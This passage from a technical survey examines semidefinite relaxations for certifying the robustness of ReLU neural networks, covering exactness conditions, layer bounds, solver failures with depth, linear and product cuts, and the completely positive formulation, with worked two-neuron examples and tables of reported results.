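The replacement matters because of how the distance depends on **z**. The constraint |**z**|² ≤ **z** · **x** places **x** beyond the plane that passes through the tip of **z** and is perpendicular to it. The nearest such **x** is at distance

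|**z**| + |x̂| cos θ

from x̂**e**, where θ is the angle between **z** and **e**. Leaning **z** away from **e** lowers the second term. Over the ball, leaning also makes **z** longer, because the true solution (ẑ − ρ)**e** is the ball's shortest vector and the surface rises on every side of it. The dome has its top at the same point, but its surface falls away from there, so **z** gains length much more slowly. Zhang concludes that the true solution is generally a local minimum over the ball but not over the hyperboloid.

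For this small network, the exact range can be worked out. The dome has a focus at the origin, which gives the length of a vector on its surface as

|**z**| = (ẑ² − ρ²)/(ρ + ẑ cos θ).

With this length, the distance is a convex function of cos θ, and its minimum is at θ = 0 if and only if

|x̂| ≤ ẑ(ẑ − ρ)/(ẑ + ρ).

With one ReLU, the corresponding condition has ρ instead of ẑ + ρ in the denominator. The second ReLU therefore narrows the range in which the SDP is exact, and for some inputs it leaves nothing. If x̂ lies at least as far below zero as ẑ lies above it, the SDP is loose for every ρ between 0 and ẑ. The values for x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1 are:

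| ρ | True distance | SDP bound, one ReLU | SDP bound, two ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.686 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.232 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.146 | 0.583 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.755 | 0.211 |

In the last two rows, the optimal **z** is perpendicular to **e**. The first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs a positive number, as in the maximisation without layer bounds.

Zhang infers that the SDP for problem (A), the search for the nearest adversarial example, is generally loose for several layers too. The inference depends on how (B) behaves as ρ tends to infinity, but his argument concerns a finite ρ. A direct calculation for two ReLUs supports the conclusion. If the output must be at least t, the SDP for (A) is exact for x̂ ≥ −t with one ReLU but only for x̂ ≥ −t/2 with two. For x̂ = −1 and t = 0.25, the true distance is 1.25 in both cases, while the SDP bound is 1 with one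 ReLU and 0.5 with two.

The semidefinite relaxation of problem (B) stays exact at any depth in the trivial case where the network's output at x̂ already lies within ρ of the target. The input vectors must then equal x̂ⱼ**e**, so the whole solution has rank one. This case is not useful for certification because the input does not need to change.

### Zhang's experiments

Zhang tested how often the SDP for (B) is exact on two networks trained to classify handwritten digits. One has three fully connected layers of 50 neurons and takes images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. The other takes images of 28 × 28 pixels and has two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. He cut each network off after its first, second or later layer and varied ρ. For each setting he solved 1,000 instances, with an image as x̂ and the activations of the previous image as the target ẑ.

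He counted a solution as rank one if the largest eigenvalue λ₁ of its matrix was more than 10³ times the second largest, λ₂. For the convolutional network, every instance passed this test with one layer and none passed with two or more. The fully connected network showed the same pattern less sharply. With one layer, the SDP was usually exact and failed most often at intermediate values of ρ, as expected from his one-layer theory. At large ρ, the trivial solution made the SDP exact again.

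The result for the convolutional network comes from a local search because a full SDP solver would have been too slow. The search, a rank-2 Burer–Monteiro method, gives every Gram vector only two coordinates, one along **e** and one perpendicular to it. If the perpendicular parts of the input vectors are zero, the solution has rank one and is optimal. If they are not, this doesn't show that the SDP is inexact, because the search may have stopped at a poor local minimum. Zhang reports that the method consistently succeeded when the SDP was exact, though this is not guaranteed. It did worse at very large and very small ρ, partly for numerical reasons. Each instance took 15 to 60 minutes.

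The rank test also does not measure how loose a bound is, so a solution that fails it may still give a nearly correct bound. The targets came from other images, so the required changes were much larger than the perturbations in robustness tests. Zhang's SDP has no layer bounds.

He also approached problem (A) through (B) on a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, by letting the target ball grow inside the half-space of misclassified outputs. The SDP was exact for ρ between 0.07 and 0.4 and for ρ of at least 60. It was loose in between, but it still always returned a valid adversarial example. A loose SDP for (B) can therefore produce an attack, although it proves nothing about robustness.

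### Layer bounds and tightness

Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the SDP has a finite value without any layer bounds, because the limits on the input already bound every later vector. The ReLU equation makes each output vector no longer than the vector that enters the neuron. But this limit weakens from layer to layer. Ueda and colleagues express it as a recursion. If the squared lengths of the vectors in one layer sum to at most T, those in the next layer sum to at most

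(1 + T) · (sum of the squares of all weights and biases between the two layers).

For layers of 200 and 100 neurons with weights of typical size 0.1, the squared weights sum to about 200, so the limit can grow 200-fold in one step. Interval constraints at the hidden layers prevent this growth. They also bound the squared length of a vector in terms of its coordinate along **e**, which excluded the false solution with **z** · **e** = 0 in the two-ReLU example.

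These constraints can greatly reduce the share of images left uncertified. The SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues left more than 90% of test images uncertified without them. With the constraints, it left 18% uncertified at ε = 0.1 on their only network with several hidden layers, which they trained on attacked images. They expected tighter layer bounds to improve the certificates further.

### Interior-point vanishing

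Ueda and colleagues came to the opposite view of layer bounds in June 2025, after studying whether solvers can solve the SDP at all. An SDP is strictly feasible if its constraints allow at least one positive definite matrix P, meaning that **a**ᵀP**a** > 0 for every nonzero vector **a**. Equivalently, the constraints must allow linearly independent Gram vectors. The optimal solution may still have rank one, because the positive definite matrix need not be the optimal one.

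Strict feasibility matters because interior-point solvers move through positive definite matrices and stop when the values of the SDP and its dual match. If both problems are strictly feasible, both have optimal solutions with equal values. Otherwise a gap may remain, and rounding errors can lead the solver to a wrong value. Ueda and colleagues use the term "interior-point vanishing" for the loss of strict feasibility as networks get deeper.

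They give two reasons for the loss.

- *Inactive neurons.* If a neuron's output has the upper bound u = 0, the interval constraint forces its vector to have length zero. P then has a zero on its diagonal and cannot be positive definite. A verifier can remove such neurons beforehand, but Ueda and colleagues note that finding every inactive neuron is about as hard as exact verification.
- *Small weights.* The smallest eigenvalue of P is at most its smallest diagonal entry, and a neuron's diagonal entry is at most (1 + T) times the sum of the squares of its own weights and bias. A single neuron with tiny weights therefore forces P close to the boundary.

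Neither reason fully explains the role of depth. The first applies only when the computed bound is zero. If preprocessing misses an inactive neuron, its computed bound is positive, and the SDP can still give that neuron a nonzero output. In the second, T grows with depth, so the limit need not shrink. A deeper network does have more neurons, and one neuron with small weights is enough.

The evidence on the effect of depth is mainly experimental. Ueda and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each and searched for the feasible matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is largest. The SDP is strictly feasible exactly when that eigenvalue is positive. They used 5 × 5 pixel images so that they could compute with 512-bit arithmetic. In a second experiment, they ran a standard solver on 350 instances of the SDP with 28 × 28 pixel images. They counted an instance as solved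 if the values of the SDP and its dual differed by less than 10⁻⁶.

| Hidden layers | Largest possible smallest eigenvalue (digits, average) | Plain SDP solved | Solved without hidden-layer bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 98% | 100% |
| 10 | 0 within numerical error | 14% | 100% |
| 12 | 0 within numerical error | 0% | 100% |
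| 16 | 0 within numerical error | 0% | 66% |

The eigenvalue falls by a factor of roughly 10 to 20 every two layers. If that decline continued, the eigenvalue at 10 layers would be about as small as the numerical error, so the interior may still exist but be too small to detect. The difference hardly matters for a solver with ordinary precision.

Ueda and colleagues tried five remedies. Rescaling the matrix or the weights barely helped. Replacing the ReLU constraint with one based on a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, also made little difference. Allowing the ReLU equation an error of 0.01 raised the success rate at 12 layers from 0% to 78%, but loosened the bound considerably. Removing the bounds at the hidden layers worked best. Existing methods failed on 41% of the 350 instances, and the remedies solved 88% of those failures.

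Layer bounds are only part of the cause. When Ueda and colleagues repeated the eigenvalue test without them, the value was several times larger at 8 layers but again indistinguishable from zero at 12 and 16.

They also tested four networks from earlier verification research, with 2 to 9 layers of 100 neurons. They report vanishing in all four, but they tested only one instance per network, at ordinary precision. Two of the values were positive, about 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, both larger than the average for the small two-layer networks that the solver handled without trouble. The test therefore provides little evidence about the two networks with positive values.

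### Whether the findings on layer bounds conflict

Ueda and colleagues conclude that layer bounds were carried over from LP methods without good reason, bring little benefit, and make the SDP harder to solve. The triangle LP needs the bounds l and u to define its chord, while the plain SDP can represent a ReLU without them. The finding on solvability does not contradict Raghunathan and colleagues, because extra constraints can tighten a relaxation and also make it harder to solve by shrinking the set of allowed matrices.

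The two papers disagree on tightness. Removing a constraint can never make a bound tighter, and the loss can grow with depth, as in the chain of ReLUs, where it rises from 0.08 for two ReLUs to 0.29 for ten. Ueda and colleagues found only a small average loss when they compared the SDP without layer bounds to a version with both layer bounds and chords. But they averaged over instances that every method had solved, which leaves out almost all networks with 10 or more layers. Their networks also had only 20 neurons per layer, so the lengths of the vectors had less room to grow than in the network of Raghunathan and colleagues. The two papers also used different measures, which matters because a modest change in a bound can decide whether many images receive a certificate.

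The claim that layer bounds are of no benefit is therefore too general. With three hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons, the verifier was useful only with layer bounds. With ten or more narrow layers, an SDP without them gives a looser bound, but the solver can usually compute it. Neither paper measured how many images an SDP without layer bounds certifies on a network that is both wide and deep.

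## Adding linear cuts to the semidefinite program (2020–2022)

For the two ReLUs in a row, adding the triangle's chord to the SDP closed the gap left by the plain SDP. The chord is a cut, a constraint that every real execution satisfies, so adding it removes only false solutions. It limits each neuron separately. Researchers have also multiplied inequalities together to build cuts that limit pairs of neurons, and these can remove false solutions that the chord allows.

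### The chord inside the SDP

Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, add one constraint per neuron to the plain SDP. For a neuron with output z, whose input y lies between l and u, it reads

P[z] ≤ k(P[y] − l) + ReLU(l), where k = (ReLU(u) − ReLU(l))/(u − l).

For an unstable neuron, this constraint is the chord of the triangle LP. For a stable neuron, it makes P[z] equal to P[y] or to 0, as in the triangle LP.

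Their Proposition 1 states that, given the same layer bounds, the new bound is never looser than the plain SDP's or the triangle LP's. The new program contains every constraint of both. For any matrix P it allows, the row with P[x], P[z] and the other single variables therefore satisfies the LP's constraints and gives the same objective value.

The new bound can also be strictly better than both the triangle LP and the plain SDP. One example adds the output of the two-neuron network with inputs x₁ and x₂ to that of a separate neuron whose interval is [−5, 1]. The true maximum of the total is 2 + 1 = 3. The triangle LP gives 3 + 1 = 4, and the plain SDP gives 2.414 + 1.125 = 3.539. Adding the chord to the SDP keeps the bound of 2.414 on the pair and lowers the bound on the single neuron to its exact value of 1, which gives 3.414.

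The chord also lets Batten and colleagues delete inactive neurons from the matrix without changing the bound. Once P[z] is 0, the interval constraint P[z²] ≤ uP[z] makes P[z²] zero as well, so the neuron's Gram vector has length zero.

Active neurons are less simple, because the chord makes **z** and **y** equal only along **e**. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x between 1 and 3, and a neuron in the next layer receives z₁ − z₂, which is always 0. The vectors **x** = (2, 1), **z₁** = (2, 1) and **z₂** = (2, 0) satisfy the ReLU equations and both chords. But **z₁** − **z₂** is (0, 1), so with interval arithmetic bounds the relaxation lets the neuron in the next layer output ½. Substituting x for both z₁ and z₂ before building the SDP avoids this error.

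### When the chord removes nothing

When a neuron has a symmetric interval and its inputs lie in a box, the plain SDP's upper bound on the output already equals the chord. Adding the chord is therefore redundant for every such neuron in the first hidden layer. This applies to the random networks of Proposition 1 in the 2018 paper, where the SDP's advantage over the triangle LP was largest.

It also covers the two-neuron example, where both intervals are [−2, 2]. At the SDP's false solution, each neuron receives 1 and outputs about 1.207, which is below the chord's limit of 1.5, so adding the chord leaves the bound at 2.414.

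*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* analyses the same geometry and also notes that the chord of an unstable neuron, together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, keeps the neuron's input y between l and u. The plain SDP has interval constraints only on the network's inputs and the neurons' outputs, so a hidden neuron's input can leave its interval.

### What Batten and colleagues measured

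The clearest test of the chord used a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which Batten and colleagues trained without adversarial images. They varied the perturbation radius ε from 0.01 to 0.05. At radii of 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, the plain SDP took longer than the triangle LP and certified fewer images. With the chord, the SDP certified more images than either. The plain SDP's weakness on single neurons therefore also reduces the number of images it certifies on a trained network.

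They then tested seven networks from earlier research on the first 100 test images of handwritten digits. An attack gives an upper limit on the share of images that any method can certify. For multi-neuron methods, the table shows the better result from the linear programs of Singh and colleagues and of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues.

| Hidden layers | ε | Upper limit from attack | Triangle LP | Multi-neuron or multi-input LP | Plain SDP | SDP with chord | Seconds per image, plain SDP | Seconds per image, with chord |
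|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100, 50 (trained on attacked images) | 0.1 | 94% | 65% | – | 82% | 91% | 3,974 | 160 |
| 500 (trained on an LP bound) | 0.1 | 80% | 79% | – | 80% | 80% | 2,453 | 12 |
| 500 (trained on a semidefinite bound) | 0.1 | 84% | 35% | – | 80% | 84% | 17,726 | 3,392 |
| 5 × 100 | 0.026 | 91% | 21% | 44.1% | – | 75% | 2,456 | 545 |
| 8 × 100 | 0.026 | 86% | 18% | 38.4% | – | 35% | 2,386 | 470 |
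| 5 × 200 | 0.015 | 96% | 30% | 60.1% | – | 92% | 16,030 | 2,133 |
| 8 × 200 | 0.015 | 91% | 27% | 52.8% | – | 42% | 19,698 | 1,874 |

The speed comes from deleting inactive neurons and replacing the single large matrix with one smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, which leaves the bound unchanged. On the networks with five hidden layers, the SDP with the chord certifies far more images than the best linear programs. With eight hidden layers it certifies fewer, and the number remains far below the upper limit from the attack.

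Batten and colleagues also tried a faster variant in which neighbouring matrices must agree on the values of the neurons they share, but not on the products of those values. On the network with five layers of 100 neurons, the variant verified 24% of inputs, compared with 75% for the full method and 21% for the triangle LP. With five layers of 200 neurons, it verified 33%, compared with 92% for the full method. In these networks, nearly all of the SDP's advantage over the LP thus depends on requiring neighbouring matrices to agree on the products.

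The gain over the plain SDP in the first three rows is harder to interpret. Batten and colleagues copied the plain SDP's shares of images certified from the 2018 paper, which used 1,000 random images and interval arithmetic bounds. Their own program used tighter bounds from symbolic interval propagation. The set-ups probably differ in other ways too. For the network trained on a semidefinite bound, the triangle LP certifies 35% of images here but only 3% in the 2018 paper. Better layer bounds cannot explain this difference, because the network has one hidden layer, for which interval arithmetic already gives exact layer bounds.

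### Multiplying inequalities

The product of two nonnegative quantities is also nonnegative. *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) uses this fact to build cuts for pairs of variables, with a three-step method called the reformulation-linearisation technique.

1. Choose two valid linear inequalities, for example x − l ≥ 0 for an input of a layer and z − l′ ≥ 0 for one of its outputs.
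2. Multiply them to obtain (z − l′)(x − l) ≥ 0, and expand the product.
3. Replace every product of variables by the matching entry of the matrix. This gives the linear constraint P[zx] ≥ lP[z] + l′P[x] − ll′.

The interval constraint of the plain SDP already has this form, since it is the product of x − l ≥ 0 and u − x ≥ 0. Lan and colleagues extend the idea to pairs of different variables. Between two neighbouring layers they use three products for each input x and output z, with u and u′ as the upper limits:

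- (z − l′)(x − l) ≥ 0,
- (z − l′)(u − x) ≥ 0,
- (u′ − z)(x − l) ≥ 0.

The cuts within a layer come from multiplying one neuron's output by the gap between another neuron's output and its upper limit, zᵢ(uⱼ − zⱼ) ≥ 0, or by the amount the other neuron's output falls below its chord. Similar products are used for pairs of network inputs. The chord product helps only when the two neurons are different, because multiplying an unstable neuron's chord by its own output and applying the ReLU equation gives P[z²] ≤ uP[z], which is the interval constraint again.

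Lan and colleagues also consider the constraint vᵢvⱼ ≥ 0 on the product of two negative parts, where v = z − y for a neuron with input y. They discard it because they say positive semidefiniteness implies it. This is true when i = j, because a squared length cannot be negative, but false for two different neurons. The two-neuron example shows how much this can matter.

### Which product removes the false solution

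At the optimum of the plain SDP, the negative parts of the two neurons are

**v₁** = (0.207, −0.5) and **v₂** = (0.207, 0.5),

so **v₁** · **v₂** ≈ 0.043 − 0.25 = −0.207. In the real network v₁v₂ is never negative, so the cut v₁v₂ ≥ 0 removes this solution. Rotations about **e** do not change inner products, and every optimal solution is such a rotation of this one. The bound therefore has to fall.

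The new value follows from the two input vectors. With **zᵢ** · **vᵢ** = 0 and a = **z₁** · **v₂** + **z₂** · **v₁**, writing 2**x₁** and 2**x₂** in terms of the outputs and negative parts and squaring gives

|**z₁** + **z₂**|² = 4|**x₁**|² + 2a − |**v₁** + **v₂**|²,

|**z₁** − **z₂**|² = 4|**x₂**|² − 2a − |**v₁** − **v₂**|².

The squared length of (**z₁** − **z₂**) + 2(**v₁** − **v₂**) cannot be negative, which together with the second equation means that 2a ≤ (4/3)|**x₂**|² + |**v₁** − **v₂**|². Inserting this into the first equation, and using the fact that neither input vector is longer than 1, yields

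|**z₁** + **z₂**|² ≤ 16/3 − 4 **v₁** · **v₂**.

With the cut, the last term cannot raise the bound, and the sum of the outputs is at most 4/√3 ≈ 2.309. The vectors **e** = (1, 0, 0), **x₁** = (0.962, −0.272, 0), **x₂** = (0, 0, 1), **z₁** = (1.155, 0, 0.667) and **z₂** = (1.155, 0, −0.667) attain this value.

The original false solution satisfies all the product constraints that Lan and colleagues keep. For example, (2 − z₁)(1 + x₂) must be nonnegative and equals 0.293 there, and z₂ times the slack in the first neuron's chord must be nonnegative and equals 0.354. The false solution also satisfies the products of the input limits with each other. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) likewise observed in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* that such products did not tighten the SDP in numerical tests.

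Cuts that multiply a negative part by an input limit tighten the bound more than v₁v₂ ≥ 0 does. Since x₂ lies between −1 and 1, both v₁(1 + x₂) and v₂(1 − x₂) are nonnegative in the real network, but they equal −0.293 at the false solution. Adding these two cuts lowers the bound to √10 − 1 ≈ 2.162. Adding the linear inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, closes the remaining gap. Batten and colleagues point out that a verifier could add such inequalities to the SDP too.

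| Relaxation of the two-neuron network | Bound (true maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Triangle LP | 3 |
| Plain SDP | 2.414 |
| Plain SDP with chords | 2.414 |
| Plain SDP with the products that Lan and colleagues keep | 2.414 |
| Plain SDP with v₁v₂ ≥ 0 | 2.309 |
| Plain SDP with v₁(1 + x₂) ≥ 0 and v₂(1 − x₂) ≥ 0 | 2.162 |
| Plain SDP with z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ | 2 |

### DeepSDP's constraint on pairs of neurons

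DeepSDP, the verifier of Fazlyab and colleagues, had coupled pairs of neurons with a quadratic constraint before either of these papers. It starts from the fact that a line through any two points of the ReLU's graph has a slope between 0 and 1. For neurons i and j this means

(zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) ≤ 0, or (zᵢ − zⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≤ 0.

DeepSDP gives each constraint a nonnegative weight and searches for the weights that prove the best bound. As Azuma and colleagues note, this program is the dual of an SDP relaxation like the ones above, so each weighted constraint corresponds to a cut on the matrix. Expanding the product and using zᵢvᵢ = zⱼvⱼ = 0 shows which cut it is:

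zᵢvⱼ + zⱼvᵢ ≥ 0.

This constraint is the sum of the two product cuts zᵢvⱼ ≥ 0 and zⱼvᵢ ≥ 0. The false solution of the two-neuron network satisfies it, because **z₁** · **v₂** and **z₂** · **v₁** are both ½. Adding the constraint therefore leaves the bound at 2.414, as would adding the two cuts separately.

The same happens in every network with one hidden layer and positive output weights. There the plain SDP puts each output at the top of its sphere, so **z** = (**y** + |**y**|**e**)/2 and **v** = (|**y**|**e** − **y**)/2. For any two neurons this gives

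**zᵢ** · **vⱼ** + **zⱼ** · **vᵢ** = (|**yᵢ**||**yⱼ**| − **yᵢ** · **yⱼ**)/2,

which is never negative, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The coupling therefore cannot improve the bound. Fazlyab and colleagues found no loss of tightness in their experiments when they dropped the couplings between neurons of the same layer, whereas couplings across several layers were very effective.

*A Unified View* treats DeepSDP's constraint as the two separate cuts, but DeepSDP applies a single weight to their sum, which is a weaker constraint. For example, take the two ReLUs in a row, z = ReLU(x) and y = ReLU(z), and write v = z − x and w = y − z for their negative parts. In the false solution without layer bounds, which has value 0.707, **z** · **w** is −¼ and **y** · **v** is ¼. Their sum is 0, so DeepSDP's constraint permits the solution, but the cut zw ≥ 0 alone would remove it. Since **y** · **w**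 = 0, the squared length of **w** equals −**z** · **w**, so the cut forces **w** to be zero and **y** to equal **z**, and the bound returns to the true value of 0.5. In practice, DeepSDP avoids this loss by using the second ReLU's interval to determine that it is always active and then treating it as linear.

To measure the effect of depth, Fazlyab and colleagues generated 100 random networks for each number of hidden layers and averaged the upper bounds on the output. Each network had 10 inputs that could each vary by 0.2. The LP bound in this comparison is the fast dual bound of Wong and Kolter, which can be looser than a fully solved triangle LP.

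| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Plain SDP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 |

The plain SDP's bound is 1% above DeepSDP's with one hidden layer and 22% above it with five. The couplings may not account for the whole gap, because DeepSDP also treats neurons it can prove stable as linear. But in a separate test on networks with 10 neurons per layer, the couplings did tighten DeepSDP's bounds, especially on deep networks. Both semidefinite bounds still grow about fourfold with each added layer after the second, so the couplings slow the loss of tightness with depth but don't stop it. Fazlyab and colleagues add that most of the couplings were redundant and that their number grows with the square of the number of neurons.

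### Choosing products by weight

Product cuts have the same size problem. Lan and colleagues use three inter-layer products for each pair of an input and a neuron, which gives 470,400 constraints between a layer of 784 inputs and a layer of 200 neurons. They therefore leave out the products within a layer and keep only a fraction of those between layers. For each neuron, they rank the inputs by the absolute value of their weights and start with the products for the largest ones, since these inputs affect the neuron most. If the bound does not prove robustness, the algorithm adds more of these products and solves the SDP again.

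Their Theorem 1 states that the resulting bound is never looser than that of the SDP with chords. Theorem 2 extends this to any fraction of the cuts and shows that the bound never loosens as the fraction grows. Both theorems hold because the cuts are valid and each larger set of cuts contains the smaller one. Neither theorem guarantees a strict improvement, and there is none in the two-neuron example.

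The cuts clearly tightened the relaxation on larger networks. On random networks with 4 to 10 hidden layers of 15 neurons, the first 20% of the cuts achieved most of the tightening. Deeper networks gained more but also required more computation. Lan and colleagues then tested five of the classifiers that Batten and colleagues had used, adding 10% of the cuts, then 20% if necessary. They reported results with interval arithmetic bounds and with the tighter symbolic bounds.

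| Hidden layers | Upper limit from attack | Chords, interval bounds | Chords, symbolic bounds | Chords and products, interval bounds | Chords and products, symbolic bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100, 50 | 94% | 80% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| 500 (trained on an LP bound) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 500 (trained on a semidefinite bound) | 84% | 80% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 5 × 100 | 91% | 60% | 75% | 82% | 90% |
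| 8 × 100 | 86% | 22% | 35% | 56% | 70% |

The plain SDP in the earlier comparison had certified 82% of images on this network in 2018. In the first row, the SDP with chords certifies 80% using interval arithmetic bounds, so the rise to 91% came mainly from better layer bounds, not the chord itself. The 2018 share can be higher than that of a tighter program because it was measured on different images. Better layer bounds also make the chord more effective, because they shorten the interval it spans.

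On the two deeper networks, the products helped more than the better layer bounds did. With eight hidden layers, symbolic bounds alone raised the share from 22% to 35%, products alone raised it to 56%, and the two together raised it to 70%. With interval bounds in both cases, adding the products increased the solving time per image from 1,900 to 3,297 seconds with five layers and from 7,119 to 10,800 seconds with eight. Lan and colleagues estimated these times from five images per network. Their times for the SDP with chords are longer than those of Batten and colleagues because the two groups used different software to convert the problem for the solver.

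The abstract reports a larger gain, from 0% to 82% of images certified, on a network with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The 0% is for the triangle LP with interval arithmetic bounds. But the network had been trained to have good interval bounds, and according to the same table, interval bound propagation alone certifies 80% of images. The more meaningful improvement is therefore from 80% to 82%, and it took 5,883 seconds per image.

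### Choosing cuts from the false solution

The ranking by weight does not depend on whether the current false solution violates a cut, and it gives no order in the two-neuron network, where all weights are 1 or −1. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* instead solves the SDP, constructs a linear constraint that real executions satisfy and the false solution violates, adds it, and repeats. The paper reports that earlier techniques based on cuts did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and that its own method reduces the gap to zero as the number of iterations increases. Lan and colleagues doubt that the method can scale, because every iteration requires solving both an SDP for the whole network and an LP.

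## The completely positive formulation and the remaining gap (2020–2022)

On the two-neuron network, none of the product cuts brought the SDP bound down to the true maximum of 2. Even an SDP with every possible product cut stays above it. To see this, list the quantities that are never negative in a real execution. They are the outputs z₁ and z₂, the negative parts v₁ and v₂, the distances 1 − x₁, 1 + x₁, 1 − x₂ and 1 + x₂ to the sides of the input box, and the amounts by which the outputs fall below their chords. The product of any two of them is a valid cut. The cuts v₁(1 + x₂) ≥ 0 and v₂(1 − x₂) ≥ 0 already give √10 − 1 ≈ 2.162, and the remaining products cannot improve on this, because the vectors

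**e** = (1, 0, 0), **x₁** = (0.897, 0.441, 0), **x₂** = (0, 0, 1), **z₁** = (1.081, 0.221, 0.816), **z₂** = (1.081, 0.221, −0.816)

attain 2.162 and satisfy all of them. What separates this false solution from a real one is a property of the whole matrix, and no condition on pairs of variables captures it.

### Completely positive and doubly nonnegative matrices

A symmetric matrix is doubly nonnegative if it is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. It is completely positive if it equals BBᵀ for some matrix B without negative entries. The Gram vectors of a doubly nonnegative matrix never form obtuse angles with one another. If the matrix is completely positive, a single rotation can also make all their coordinates nonnegative.

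Every completely positive matrix is doubly nonnegative. The converse holds for matrices with up to four rows but fails for larger ones, by a theorem of Maxfield and Minc cited in *The cone of 5 × 5 completely positive matrices* (Pfeffer and Samper, 2021). *Conic approach to quantum graph parameters using linear optimization* (2013) discusses a counterexample with five rows. Its rows correspond to five variables arranged in a ring, and its entries are 1 on the diagonal, (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618 for each pair of neighbours and 0 for every other pair. These entries are nonnegative and the smallest eigenvalue is 0, so the matrix is doubly nonnegative.

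If the matrix were completely positive, it would be a sum of terms **p****p**ᵀ with nonnegative vectors **p**. Because of the zeros, no **p** can have positive entries at two variables that are not neighbours, so each **p** has at most two positive entries, a and b. Each term adds a² + b² to the diagonal and ab to one pair of neighbours. Since a² + b² ≥ 2ab, the diagonal total would have to be at least twice the total over the five pairs of neighbours. But the diagonal total is 5 and twice the neighbour total is 6.18, so the matrix is not completely positive.

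Checking whether a matrix is doubly nonnegative is easy. According to Pfeffer and Samper, deciding whether a matrix is completely positive is co-NP-complete, so a fast general test for complete positivity is unlikely to exist.

### Verification as a completely positive program

In *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, Brown, Schmerling, Azizan and Pavone (2022) use this class of matrices to write the verification problem exactly as a convex program. They first express the problem in nonnegative variables. They represent each neuron by its output z and its negative part v, and split each input in the same way into x⁺ − x⁻. Slack variables turn the limits on the inputs into equations, so that x ≤ 1 becomes x + s = 1 with s ≥ 0. All remaining constraints are linear equations.

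As in the plain SDP, the matrix P holds the pairwise products of the constant 1 and all these variables. The program maximises the same linear objective subject to four conditions.

- Every linear equation holds for the entries P[z], P[v], P[x⁺] and so on.
- The square of every linear equation holds for the entries that stand for products. For x + s = 1, this means P[(x + s)²] = 1.
- P[zv] = 0 for every neuron, and P[x⁺x⁻] = 0 for every input.
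- P is completely positive.

Brown and colleagues derive exactness from a general theorem that Burer proved in 2009. For a bounded input set, a direct argument is short.

1. Write P as a sum of terms **p****p**ᵀ with nonnegative **p**, and let ξ be the entry of **p** that belongs to the constant 1. The squares ξ² add up to 1, so they can serve as weights.
2. Each linear equation and its square together say that a certain combination of Gram vectors has component b along **e** and length |b|. It must then equal b**e**, so every term satisfies the equation after division by ξ.
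3. P[zv] is the sum of the products zv over all terms. No summand is negative and the total is 0, so zv = 0 in every term.
4. Each term, divided by its ξ, is therefore a real execution on an input inside the permitted set. (A term with ξ = 0 would need slacks that add up to 0, which makes the whole term zero.) The objective is a weighted average of real outputs and cannot exceed the true maximum.

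The problem is as hard as before, but all of the difficulty is now in the last of the four conditions. Replacing "completely positive" with "doubly nonnegative" gives an ordinary SDP. Step 2 still holds because it uses only positive semidefiniteness. Step 3 fails because terms with negative entries can cancel, and a slack can be negative in one term as long as its weighted average is nonnegative. This is what allows the false solution with value 2.162.

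The doubly nonnegative matrices are also the outermost set in a sequence that Parrilo constructed in 2000. The sets shrink towards the completely positive matrices, and each leads to an SDP. Later sets give tighter bounds, but Brown and colleagues note that their SDPs grow quickly.

### How the program states the input box

The slack variables matter as much as the class of matrices. Suppose the two-neuron program keeps completely positive matrices for the constant, the outputs and the negative parts, but encodes the box only as P[x₁²] ≤ 1 and P[x₂²] ≤ 1, as the plain SDP does. Its value is then 4/√3 ≈ 2.309. The cut v₁v₂ ≥ 0 alone gives this upper bound, and the following mixture of three real executions attains it.

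| Weight | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ | z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.155 | 0 | 1.155 | 1.155 | 2.309 |
| 1/6 | 0.577 | 1.732 | 2.309 | 0 | 2.309 |
| 1/6 | 0.577 | −1.732 | 0 | 2.309 | 2.309 |

The network outputs 2.309 at all three inputs, but none of them lies in the box. The constraint allows them because it limits only the weighted averages of x₁² and x₂², which are (2/3)(4/3) + (1/3)(1/3) = 1 and (1/3) · 3 = 1. Adding slacks rules out this mixture, because 1 − x₁ would be −0.155 in the first execution and every term of a completely positive matrix has only nonnegative entries. Every input in a mixture must then lie in the box, and the bound is 2.

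| Matrix condition | Box as P[x₁²] ≤ 1, P[x₂²] ≤ 1 | Box with nonnegative slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly nonnegative | 2.309 | 2.162 |
| Completely positive | 2.309 | 2 |

With the box in its quadratic form, the harder class of matrices gains nothing on this network.

### The existing SDPs in order of tightness

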